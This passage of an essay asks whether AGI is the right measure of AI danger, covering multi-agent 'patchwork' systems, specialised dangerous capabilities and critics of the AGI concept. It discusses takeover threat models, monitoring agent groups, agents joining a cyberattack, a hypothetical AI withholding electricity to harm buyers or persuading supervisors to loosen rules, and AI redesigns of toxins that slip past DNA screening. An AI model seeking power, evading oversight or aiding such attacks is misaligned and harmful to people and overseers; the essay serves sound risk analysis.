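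*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group as one agent. If someone changes what the members want or how they behave, an observer could work out the consequences member by member, or could use a simpler model in which the whole group is one agent pursuing one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the consequences of every change under consideration.

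They apply this to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards. The actor chooses whatever action the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to predict the true reward as accurately as possible. Neither part pursues the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises it. The pair is therefore a simple case of a group with a goal that none of its members has. The proof covers one decision at a time and assumes that both parts respond in the best way available to them.

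Another of their results is that a group is not an agent in any meaningful sense if every member keeps to the same policy however the others' policies change, and the simple model preserves all the information that goes into the group's decision. Such a group can't adjust because its members never do. The result doesn't rule out collective agency among AI agents that learn from or adapt to one another.

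A simulation of voting shows how much the organisation of a group matters. Five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well they could predict the outcome by treating each country as one agent. They compared their predictions with a baseline that assumed nothing had changed.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline |
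|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule charges voters for the effect their votes have on others, and the random dictator rule lets one randomly chosen citizen decide. The countries behaved much like single agents under the first two rules but not under the third. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept with unrealistically simple assumptions, and it contains no AI agents.

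Their work separates agency from generality, which tend to be conflated in the patchwork hypothesis. An actor-critic system that plays one video game is a collective agent but is very narrow, while a market of AI agents might be able to do almost any job without having any goal as a whole. Carlsmith's account of a takeover requires planning in pursuit of objectives, so a patchwork AGI would fit it only if the network, or some part of it, also acted as an agent. A fully automated company seems more likely to meet that condition than an open market.

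### Would one integrated agent do better?

The essayist Gwern Branwen and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have objected to this kind of picture, arguing that integrated agents may outcompete services. A company that has to pass every decision between separate systems, with people approving the important ones, could lose to a rival that lets one agent do the whole job. Drexler replies that AGI agents would offer no compelling value, since services could already do anything the agents could. He also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because they can take an AI system's advice and still decide for themselves.

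So far the evidence is mixed. Drexler expected specialised services, but the leading products since then have been general models that translate, write code and interpret images. Single systems have also been gaining some of the abilities that a group would otherwise supply. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours, whereas METR's May 2026 estimate for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. But many agent products consist of several cooperating agents.

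A theoretical argument favours the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that sees everything relevant to a question, $C$, with one that sees only colleagues' messages about it, $M$. Because the messages come from $C$, they cannot contain more information about the correct answer, $Y$:

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

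Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out useful facts but can't add any that weren't in the original. The argument assumes the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered texts, so a group that divides up the reading may do better.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, using Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5. They gave the single agent and five kinds of group the same reasoning limit, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process). At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, several of the groups did better. At every larger limit, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a group that debated its answers and 37.6% for one that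 worked in sequence.

Many earlier studies had made groups look better by letting them do more work than the single models they were compared with. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a model that answered only once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that could do this or that had the same budget as the group.

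In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote of five answers, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate seemed to help only because it began with five attempts.

Discussion is also expensive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers a model could give for the price of one debate. If $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the number is:

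$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. When the question and answer are equally long, $r$ is one half, so five agents debating for two rounds cost as much as 20 separate answers. Ten agents cost as much as 65. Doubling the group more than triples the bill, because every agent has to read what every other agent wrote. A coordinator that deals with each agent separately avoids much of this, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI groups to need fewer layers of management than human ones for that reason.

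These studies mostly gave every agent the same information, whereas a patchwork relies on agents with different skills, tools and data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer. When they have different evidence, the group may know something that no member does. Suppose three agents each see one coin and must work out whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or two of the coins doesn't help, but seeing all three settles the question. Agents still have to share what they know and interpret it correctly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with divided evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four answers.

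Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest of these comparisons on tasks that involve many steps and tool use, testing 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better, in relative terms, than a single agent. This supports the patchwork hypothesis on nearly the same task that Tomašev and colleagues used as their example. Groups that communicated directly did 9.2% better at searching the web. In a planning game where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

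Groups therefore seem to help when a job splits into pieces that agents can do separately. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that holds, groups will lose their advantage on today's tasks as models improve, though people may then use groups for harder tasks. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance. However, that model picks the best team structure for 87% of the task configurations held back to test it.

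Mistakes can build up in a group. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers $n$ agents that each make a mistake with probability $p$, in a job that fails if any mistake gets through. If a checker catches a share $d$ of the mistakes, the chance of failure is:

$$P(\text{failure})=1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If ten agents each do one piece of a task with a 5% error rate, the group will fail 40% of the time without a checker, eight times as often as one agent doing one piece. A checker that catches three quarters of the mistakes reduces this to about 12%. Kim and colleagues measured a similar pattern, in which groups without central checks amplified errors 17.2 times and groups with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The 40% and 12% figures hold only if agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model may well share blind spots, and a checker built on that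 model could miss the mistakes that the others make.

This makes long plans hard for a loose collection of agents, and a plan to take over from people would be long. But a comparison at equal budgets measures efficiency, and a group doesn't have to be efficient to be dangerous. An attacker may be willing to spend twenty times as much on a group if it can get into a network that a single agent can't. Groups can also work on many targets at once, and they can be large. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

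### Where the generality comes from

Some of a patchwork's generality might come from people. A network of agents could design a chemical but have to pay a technician to mix it, or ask a lawyer to sign a document. If people are allowed to fill every gap, the hypothesis becomes trivial, since an ordinary office that uses chatbots can already do a wide range of work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks, they would call the result patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. If a person sets the goals and decides who does what, most of the generality comes from people.

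This distinction is sensible for loss of control, because people who direct a network can usually stop it. It matters less for misuse, where attackers can supply the goals and the general understanding themselves.

The coordinating agent is another possible source of generality. In the financial report, Agent A has to understand the request, choose the right specialists, notice if Agent C has misread a filing and summarize the results sensibly. It needs broad knowledge to manage programmers, even if it programs poorly itself. A network planning a takeover would need a coordinator that understood power in the way Carlsmith describes, and such a coordinator might already be close to general. Only the version in which prices direct the work, without a coordinator, clearly avoids this problem. Nobody has shown that a market of narrow agents could carry out a secret plan while opponents tried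 to stop it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a collection of specialists counts as intelligent. Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that it does, in response to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They think real intelligence does "more with less", as when physicists use the same inverse square law for gravity and electric charge, and they contrast this with a mere assemblage of calculators. Kilov replies that human experts are often closer to the calculators. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in a *Where's Waldo?* picture, chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players adapted less well than novices to arbitrary changes in the rules. Kilov thinks that if human expertise this narrow still counts as intelligence, millions of specialised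 AI modules could count as general intelligence.

His evidence shows that expertise transfers badly between fields, but not that people are only collections of expertise, because the radiologist can decide to learn bridge. A fixed set of specialists can't learn a new field when a problem fits none of them, and people resisting an attack would try to create such problems. Drexler's service for developing new services would let the network learn, but it would also make it much more general.

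These arguments leave the link between generality and danger largely intact, because a network that is good enough at most cognitive tasks is an AGI, whatever its members are like. Drexler, and Tomašev and colleagues, show how a group could be general even if no single model in it is. That is a good reason to monitor groups as well as models.

To show that, someone would need a group that could cause a catastrophe while remaining bad at most cognitive tasks. For the imaginary takeover plan with six skills, the group might consist of six specialists, one for each skill, and an agent that coordinates them. Such a group would not be a patchwork AGI, and monitors who looked for ability across many fields would probably overlook it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that groups can do harm before they reach AGI, and they intend their market-based safeguards to cover those groups too.

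## The case that a few specialised skills are enough

People who already have most of the skills for an attack need help only with the part they can't do, so they don't need AGI or even a team of AI agents. Some researchers therefore want governments to watch for particular dangerous abilities, even in systems that are limited in other ways.

*Superintelligence Strategy* names three such abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want policy to depend on progress in these three rather than on whether a system has crossed some threshold for AGI. They see no clear threshold because they expect abilities to arrive at different times. AI might master calculus before it learns to drive, for example. They keep the word "superintelligence", which they consider less vague than "AGI".

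### Why these three abilities

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had only limited expertise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a similar group with AI guidance could do far worse, particularly with a virus. Sarin harms the people it reaches, whereas a virus makes more of itself. If each infected person infects $R$ others, the number of new cases in the $n$th round of infection is:

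$$N=R^n$$

With $R=2$, a single case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round. But if vaccines or isolation reduce $R$ to 0.9, each case leads on average to only ten in total, counting itself, and the outbreak dies out. The danger from expert virology therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are pessimistic, because they expect treatments to lag behind new threats, and many viruses still have no cure.

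They are pessimistic about cyber defence for a different reason. The software that runs power and water systems often goes without security fixes for years, sometimes decades. Operators may be unable to interrupt the service to install them, or the company that wrote the software may have closed. Defenders have to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. The damage can also last, since some power grid transformers take years to replace. The argument is weaker for frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser.

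Autonomous AI research is dangerous because of what it could produce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class AI research, each working at 100 times human speed, which in theory equals the labour of a million people. A much smaller gain would be enough for their argument, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. They think a full-speed attempt would very probably end in loss of control, because today's safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. If humans did keep control, the country that ran the attempt might dominate its rivals, which is why their strategy also includes deterrence.

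### Dangerous but bad at ordinary tasks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, so hearing and lasting memory are better examples. A model with neither would lose 20 of the 100 points in the scoring system that Hendrycks later helped to design, but being unable to hear wouldn't stop it from attacking a power company.

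Someone defending a hospital network has to worry about what an AI system does best. The system's weaknesses help the defender only if the attack requires a skill that the system lacks and nobody else can supply.

In practice, people can often supply the abilities that a specialised AI lacks. Black Hat MEA's industry newsletter *Attackers don't need AGI* describes cyberattacks in which AI does the operational work and people step in at critical decisions. The attackers gain speed and scale from AI without trusting it to run the whole operation.

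American policy briefly reflected a similar view of biology. A White House order, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). Such a model could therefore fall under the order even if a chatbot of the same size would not.

### What specialised models have produced

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues, describes the best-known experiment. It began when Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American drug company to speak about how others might misuse its technology. The company's researchers had never considered misuse before. Their program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules that might treat a disease, and it normally penalises any that it predicts to be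 toxic. For the experiment, they made it reward predicted toxicity instead.

In less than six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the model predicted that some of them would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the job ran on a 2015 Mac.

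Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect such a program, but not that its new molecules were toxic. People chose the goal, changed the scoring and recognised the known weapons among the results. A chemist would still have had to work out how to make a molecule, then make it and test it. A laboratory that tested ten a week would need about 77 years to test all 40,000. An attacker would need only one that worked, but the program couldn't identify it with certainty.

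*Superintelligence Strategy* does not include toxic chemistry among its three abilities, perhaps because sarin, unlike a virus, cannot spread from person to person. The 2022 experiment is good evidence that a narrow system can produce dangerous ideas, but weaker evidence that one could cause a catastrophe.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence would produce a hazardous protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a different chain can sometimes fold into much the same shape and do the same job, just as a paraphrase can keep the meaning of a sentence. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether open-source AI design tools could produce versions of hazardous proteins that the software would miss. The researchers worked with four DNA companies and published the results in *Science*.

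Microsoft researchers used AI to generate roughly 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Biosecurity screening software caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a patch, which the team distributed to DNA companies around the world. The patched software still missed about 3% of the variants.

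This study, too, was done entirely on computers. The team made none of the proteins, so it couldn't tell how many would still do harm, and redesigning a protein can easily stop it from working. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied the question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Their *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* describes the true severity of the original weakness as unclear, because the first study had included no laboratory tests.

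The same problem affects protein design in general. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that developers are still improving their tools' ability to predict which proteins will work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that people still need laboratory tests to find out whether a designed protein or molecule works as intended.

Work on viral genomes comes closer to the danger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind, because viruses copy themselves. Genomic language models learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Researchers have used them to help create new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concern that people could use similar methods on other small viruses, including some that might cause a pandemic.

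Bacteriophages don't infect people, so success with them doesn't show that a model could design a human virus. A genome is also only a sequence until someone has the DNA made, gets it into living cells and checks whether working viruses emerge. People with laboratories did that work, but their share may shrink because biological models increasingly let researchers replace trial and error with predictions.

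### Danger from the power a system is given

A limited system can also be dangerous because of what people connect it to. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, thinks the existential threat is "super-power", not superintelligence. His example is an AI with much less than human intelligence that people put in control of nuclear weapons. This is a problem for Carlsmith's view that people could probably contain an AI that doesn't seek power, because it would have only the power it started with. An AI that started with a nuclear arsenal would already have enough power to cause a catastrophe.

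Suppose a program does nothing except look for missile launches in satellite images. It checks once a minute, and it raises a false alarm only once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 41%. If a government lets the program launch missiles in response, but an officer catches a share $c$ of the false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch within $t$ years is:

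$$P\approx 1-e^{-0.5256\,(1-c)\,t}$$

| Share of false alarms the officer catches | Chance of a mistaken launch within five years |
|---|---|
| None (no officer) | 93% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 2.6% |

These figures assume that false alarms are independent. In reality they might cluster, for example if unusual sunlight triggered them for several minutes. The program is extremely accurate and has no goals and no concept of a missile. The outcome depends mostly on whether and how well someone checks its alarms.

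Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that as AI speeds up fighting, officers' approval could become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". A small mistake might then lead to retaliation before anyone could intervene. They call this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. They want severe or escalatory attacks to require explicit human approval.

An AI system could also make war more likely without controlling any weapons. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because the enemy can't find and destroy them all first. A program that located submarines from sensor data would weaken that deterrent, even if it could do nothing else. A country that expected a rival to have such a program soon might be tempted to attack before the program was ready.

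Gradual loss of human influence doesn't require an AI agent either. The competition that could push a company to rely on AGI could also push it to rely on many systems that each do one job, such as setting prices or approving loans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that people would slowly lose the skills they need to take charge again, and that switching off the AI would become as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

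Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions. But they warn against treating all delegation as the start of a catastrophe. People can still change course if they keep the right to overrule a system and have something to replace it with. The loss of control would become permanent only if those options disappeared too.

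A company would be more likely to hand over its whole business to a general system than to a narrow one. But a military might connect a narrow system to a weapon because the system did one urgent task better than any person. The argument that dangerous AI doesn't require AGI is therefore stronger for sudden accidents with weapons than for a gradual transfer of authority across society.

### From a dangerous output to a catastrophe

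A list of molecules can lead to a catastrophe only if someone makes the weapon and delivers it, and defenders fail to stop it or limit the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each of these steps needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others. The chemical and protein experiments provide evidence about design, but very little about production or delivery.

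How much this matters depends on who uses the model. A lone amateur could do nothing with 40,000 molecular structures. A state weapons programme already has chemists and laboratories, so a design tool could save it a lot of work. But such a state may be able to build terrible weapons without AI, and it has reason to fear retaliation. A specialised tool would probably make the greatest difference to groups in between, such as a well-funded one with trained staff that lacks one kind of expertise. Amateurs would need broader help, which is why researchers have also tested whether general chatbots help novices with laboratory work.

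The protein study is some evidence against the idea that attackers will always be ahead. Researchers found the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it, and they had distributed a fix by the time they published. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said it would be harder to predict whether wholly new proteins would be dangerous. Screening software can compare a redesigned toxin with the original, but a wholly new toxin might have no original.

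*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) gives a more pessimistic view of screening and describes current predictive filters as unreliable even for known threats. It recommends investing in a faster response, including rapid laboratory testing and factories that can switch quickly to new products. This would help even if a dangerous sequence got past every filter. In the earlier example, an outbreak with $R=2$ grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds of infection, so bringing $R$ below one ten rounds sooner could prevent a very large share of infections.

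### Do the three abilities require general intelligence?

A more fundamental objection is that none of the three abilities is really narrow. An expert virologist reads papers, plans experiments and works out why they failed. A sophisticated hacker has to know how to write code and how the target organisation works, and may have to deceive its employees. Fully autonomous AI research requires mathematics, programming and good judgement about which experiments are worth running.

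Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's evidence on virology fits this objection. They say that some leading AI systems without bioweapons safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests, but those tests include questions that require much broader knowledge than MegaSyn has. MegaSyn can propose a molecule, but it can't help someone who has tried and failed to make it. If all systems with expert-level virology skills turn out to be general-purpose models, "a few specialised skills" may be a misleading description of what makes them dangerous.

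This doesn't mean they must be AGI. A model could have all the skills of a human virologist, which would make it much broader than MegaSyn, and still fall far short of competence at most cognitive tasks.

A general model might also make up for the limits of a specialised one. RAND has tested whether AI agents built on language models can choose the right biological tool and perform simple operations with two existing tools. If agents become good at this, a user could describe a goal in ordinary language and leave the technical work to the agent. Neither the agent nor the tool would need to be AGI, though the user would still face the problems of production and delivery.

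Autonomous AI research is the hardest of the three to separate from AGI. A system that could do all of it, including choosing the research questions and learning from failures over many months, would need abilities that are useful in many other jobs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superintelligence, if it comes, to emerge from this research, so the catastrophe they fear most from the research might well involve a system more general than AGI. They can still argue that waiting for AGI would be a mistake, because people could lose control of the research before it produced AGI.

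## The case that AGI is the wrong measure of danger

The term "AGI" has become more important in recent years but no better defined, as Keep the Future Human observes. Some critics conclude that people should measure AI's danger another way, but their reasons conflict. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks AI could be very dangerous without being AGI. Milton Mueller, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write about technology and policy, think talk of AGI exaggerates the danger. Four academics writing in *Nature* think AGI is already here, which would mean that its arrival gave no warning of danger.

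### Bengio on jagged abilities

According to Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Bengio called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless" when he launched the International AI Safety Report at a summit in India on 20 February 2026. His reason was that AI systems would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". A few days earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had put AGI five to eight years away. If Bengio is right, that forecast is a poor guide to when the danger begins. He thinks some systems may already have dangerous abilities, and that finding out takes careful scientific testing.

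The safety report mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This ability is specific and measurable, and people can worry about it without agreeing on what AGI means. But it could also help defenders, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

A little notation shows what Bengio's argument depends on. Let $t_i$ be the date on which AI matches a capable person at ability $i$, and let $D$ be the set of abilities that a particular attack requires. On a strict definition, AGI arrives only with the last ability of all:

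$$t_{\text{attack}}=\max_{i\in D}t_i\;\le\;\max_{\text{all }i}t_i=t_{\text{AGI}}$$

If AGI requires ten abilities that arrive one a year, an attack that needs only the first three becomes possible seven years before AGI. If all ten arrive within a few months of one another, AGI is a reasonable measure of danger. Bengio's point therefore holds only while abilities remain uneven, a condition he stated.

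The inequality also assumes that an attacker needs only ordinary human competence. An attack that required more skill than any living expert has might become possible only after AGI.

### Power-intelligence

*Defining dangerous AI*, a 2025 paper in *AI and Ethics*, proposes a replacement for AGI as a way to think about existential risk. It objects that AGI describes a system's abilities without accounting for the other agents around it, even though they may affect what the system can do and how it behaves.

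The proposed measure, power-intelligence, is an agent's capacity to influence a class of similar environments that contain several agents. To be dangerous, an AI must have both high power-intelligence and relations with other agents that might reward it for harming them. The paper examines relations of competition, dependence and complementarity (where agents benefit from what the others contribute).

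Suppose an AI only sells electricity. It normally sells 100 units an hour at \$50 each and earns \$5,000. If it holds back 20 units, the shortage pushes the price up to \$80, and it earns \$6,400 from the remaining 80. It could do the same in any market where it controls a similar share of the supply, so its power-intelligence over such markets is high. A chatbot that can discuss law, medicine and music but has no electricity to sell has almost no power-intelligence over these markets.

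Whether the trader has a reason to cause a shortage depends on its relations with others:

| Relation | Average gain from holding back 20 units |
|---|---|
| It competes with buyers over the price | \$1,400 |
| Its profits are pooled with those of a factory that buys 60 units | −\$400 |
| It depends on a regulator that catches it half the time and fines it \$5,000 | −\$1,100 |

The AI is equally skilled in all three rows, but only the first gives it an incentive to harm buyers. Testing the AI alone in a laboratory would miss that incentive. An assessor would need to know who the AI deals with and what it stands to gain from them. The approach also suggests that a larger fine may be enough to prevent the harm, without any change to the AI.

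However, the verdict depends heavily on which environments the assessor includes. If the trader can also send emails, it may have influence that nobody thought to measure. The definition also fits some dangers badly. A program that mistakes sunlight for a missile launch could start a war without any incentive to harm anyone. MegaSyn, the program that proposed toxic molecules, has no interests either, so an assessor would have to treat the program and its user as one agent.

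The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* reaches a similar conclusion about AGI with a simpler argument. It argues that a system can pay or persuade people to supply the skills it lacks, so the danger depends on how much strategic power the system has in its situation. The agents it describes are better than people at strategy, so its concern is closer to Bostrom's than to the example of the electricity trader.

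### Critics who think AGI inflates the danger

If a system's influence depends on its surroundings, people may be able to keep a very capable system harmless by controlling those surroundings. Critics who think the alarm about AGI is exaggerated rely on a version of this idea.

Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He objects that people who fear AGI often assume it would have autonomy and physical power. A system could answer every question correctly without any aims of its own, and it couldn't open a dam without access to the controls. This is a sound objection to assuming that intelligence automatically brings power, but it is less reassuring about systems that companies deliberately build to pursue goals and connect to tools.

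In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that one had exploded and because its use had immediate effects. They think AGI will have neither property. They wrote after OpenAI released its model o3, which some commentators called AGI while others saw only a marginal improvement.

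Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, is slow. Companies must develop useful products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments may have to change the law. Electricity and computers took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, a rate at which an economy takes more than 23 years to double. They therefore expect no sudden shock when a model passes some threshold of ability.

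Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AGI would cause mass unemployment within months, but a poor reason to worry less about misuse. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, but a criminal gang can start using one the same day. Slow diffusion may even help attackers, because the power and water companies that take years to install security fixes are likely to be slow to adopt AI defences too. Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI for later essays, so their argument doesn't cover the flash wars that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear.

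Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" partly by its ability to prove unsolved theorems and partly by its freedom to order materials and give people directions. They point out that people can withhold that freedom no matter how good the system becomes at proving theorems. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

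The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are ways of gaining power. A system that is good at hacking can break into computers it isn't authorized to use, and a persuasive one may talk its supervisor into relaxing the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan say they answer such objections in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their case also requires companies to keep supervising their systems under competitive pressure, and one careless company could be enough to cause a disaster.

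They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. But if abilities spread that quickly, dangerous ones will too, making it harder to keep an expert hacking system away from criminals.

They come close to *Superintelligence Strategy* on one danger. They concede that AI might improve itself without limit and that this could bring sudden changes, so they want early warning systems. They add that AGI could exist long before or long after such self-improvement.

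A milder complaint is that AGI distracts from better goals. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a poll by the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The poll measures what researchers want to work on and can't show that AGI would be harmless, since someone who feared AGI would probably give the same answer.

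### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the *Noema* essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading models had already achieved the key property of generality. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes a similar claim. It informally defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and concludes that if individual people have general intelligence, so do today's language models.

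Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and they see no reason to require the third of machines, since nobody requires it of people.

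Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. In their example, the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it answered accurately, even if it spoke only when asked a question. Aguirre's AGI, however, acts independently, and the systems that worry Carlsmith make and carry out plans. An oracle does neither, so even if AGI in Chen and colleagues' sense arrived without a catastrophe, that would be very little evidence that AGI in Aguirre's sense would be safe.

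Philosophers have disputed the claim itself. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss a demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

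Maudlin's objection matters less for security than for philosophy. If the table contained working instructions for a power-grid attack, the grid's owners would have the same problem whether or not the table was intelligent. They would want to know whether the table could respond when they changed their defences.

A law that took effect when AGI arrived should already apply if Chen and colleagues are right. If they are wrong, officials would still have to explain why, and a developer could hire equally distinguished experts to argue the other side. Chen and colleagues call the recognition of AGI a "wake-up call", but recognizing AGI after it has arrived would not give people time to prepare for its arrival.

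### LeCun on specialisation

The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects AGI as a goal because he thinks nothing is general, including people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made people good at the tasks they needed for survival and left them unable to see what they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is poor at chess compared with a computer, but people think he is good because they compare him with other people.

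Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. This dispute hardly matters to the question of risk, because people invented nuclear weapons with whatever generality they have, and an AI wouldn't need more than that to be dangerous.

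Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no method of guessing the next toss is better than another. A method does well only when it suits the problems it is used on. The researchers add that a system with limited energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and they conclude that an AI used for folding proteins shouldn't also be used for folding laundry.

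The theorem rules out a system that excels at every possible task, but an AGI only has to do the tasks people can do. Those tasks are far from random, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related ones together can help. How general one system can become is therefore a practical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to surpass people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They are writing about the aims of research, but fast learning would also complicate safety testing. A system that knew no virology on the day of its test might be an expert a week later, so testers would have to check both whether it had a dangerous skill and how quickly it could learn one.

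The new term has some of AGI's vagueness. Goldfeder and colleagues reject several definitions of AGI because nobody could measure progress towards them, but they don't say what makes a task useful enough to count.

### What a vague concept can still mark

A concept can be vague and still refer to something real. Nobody can name the day Britain became an industrial country, but the change was enormous. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous, similarly argue that people can recognise clear cases of intelligence without an exact boundary.

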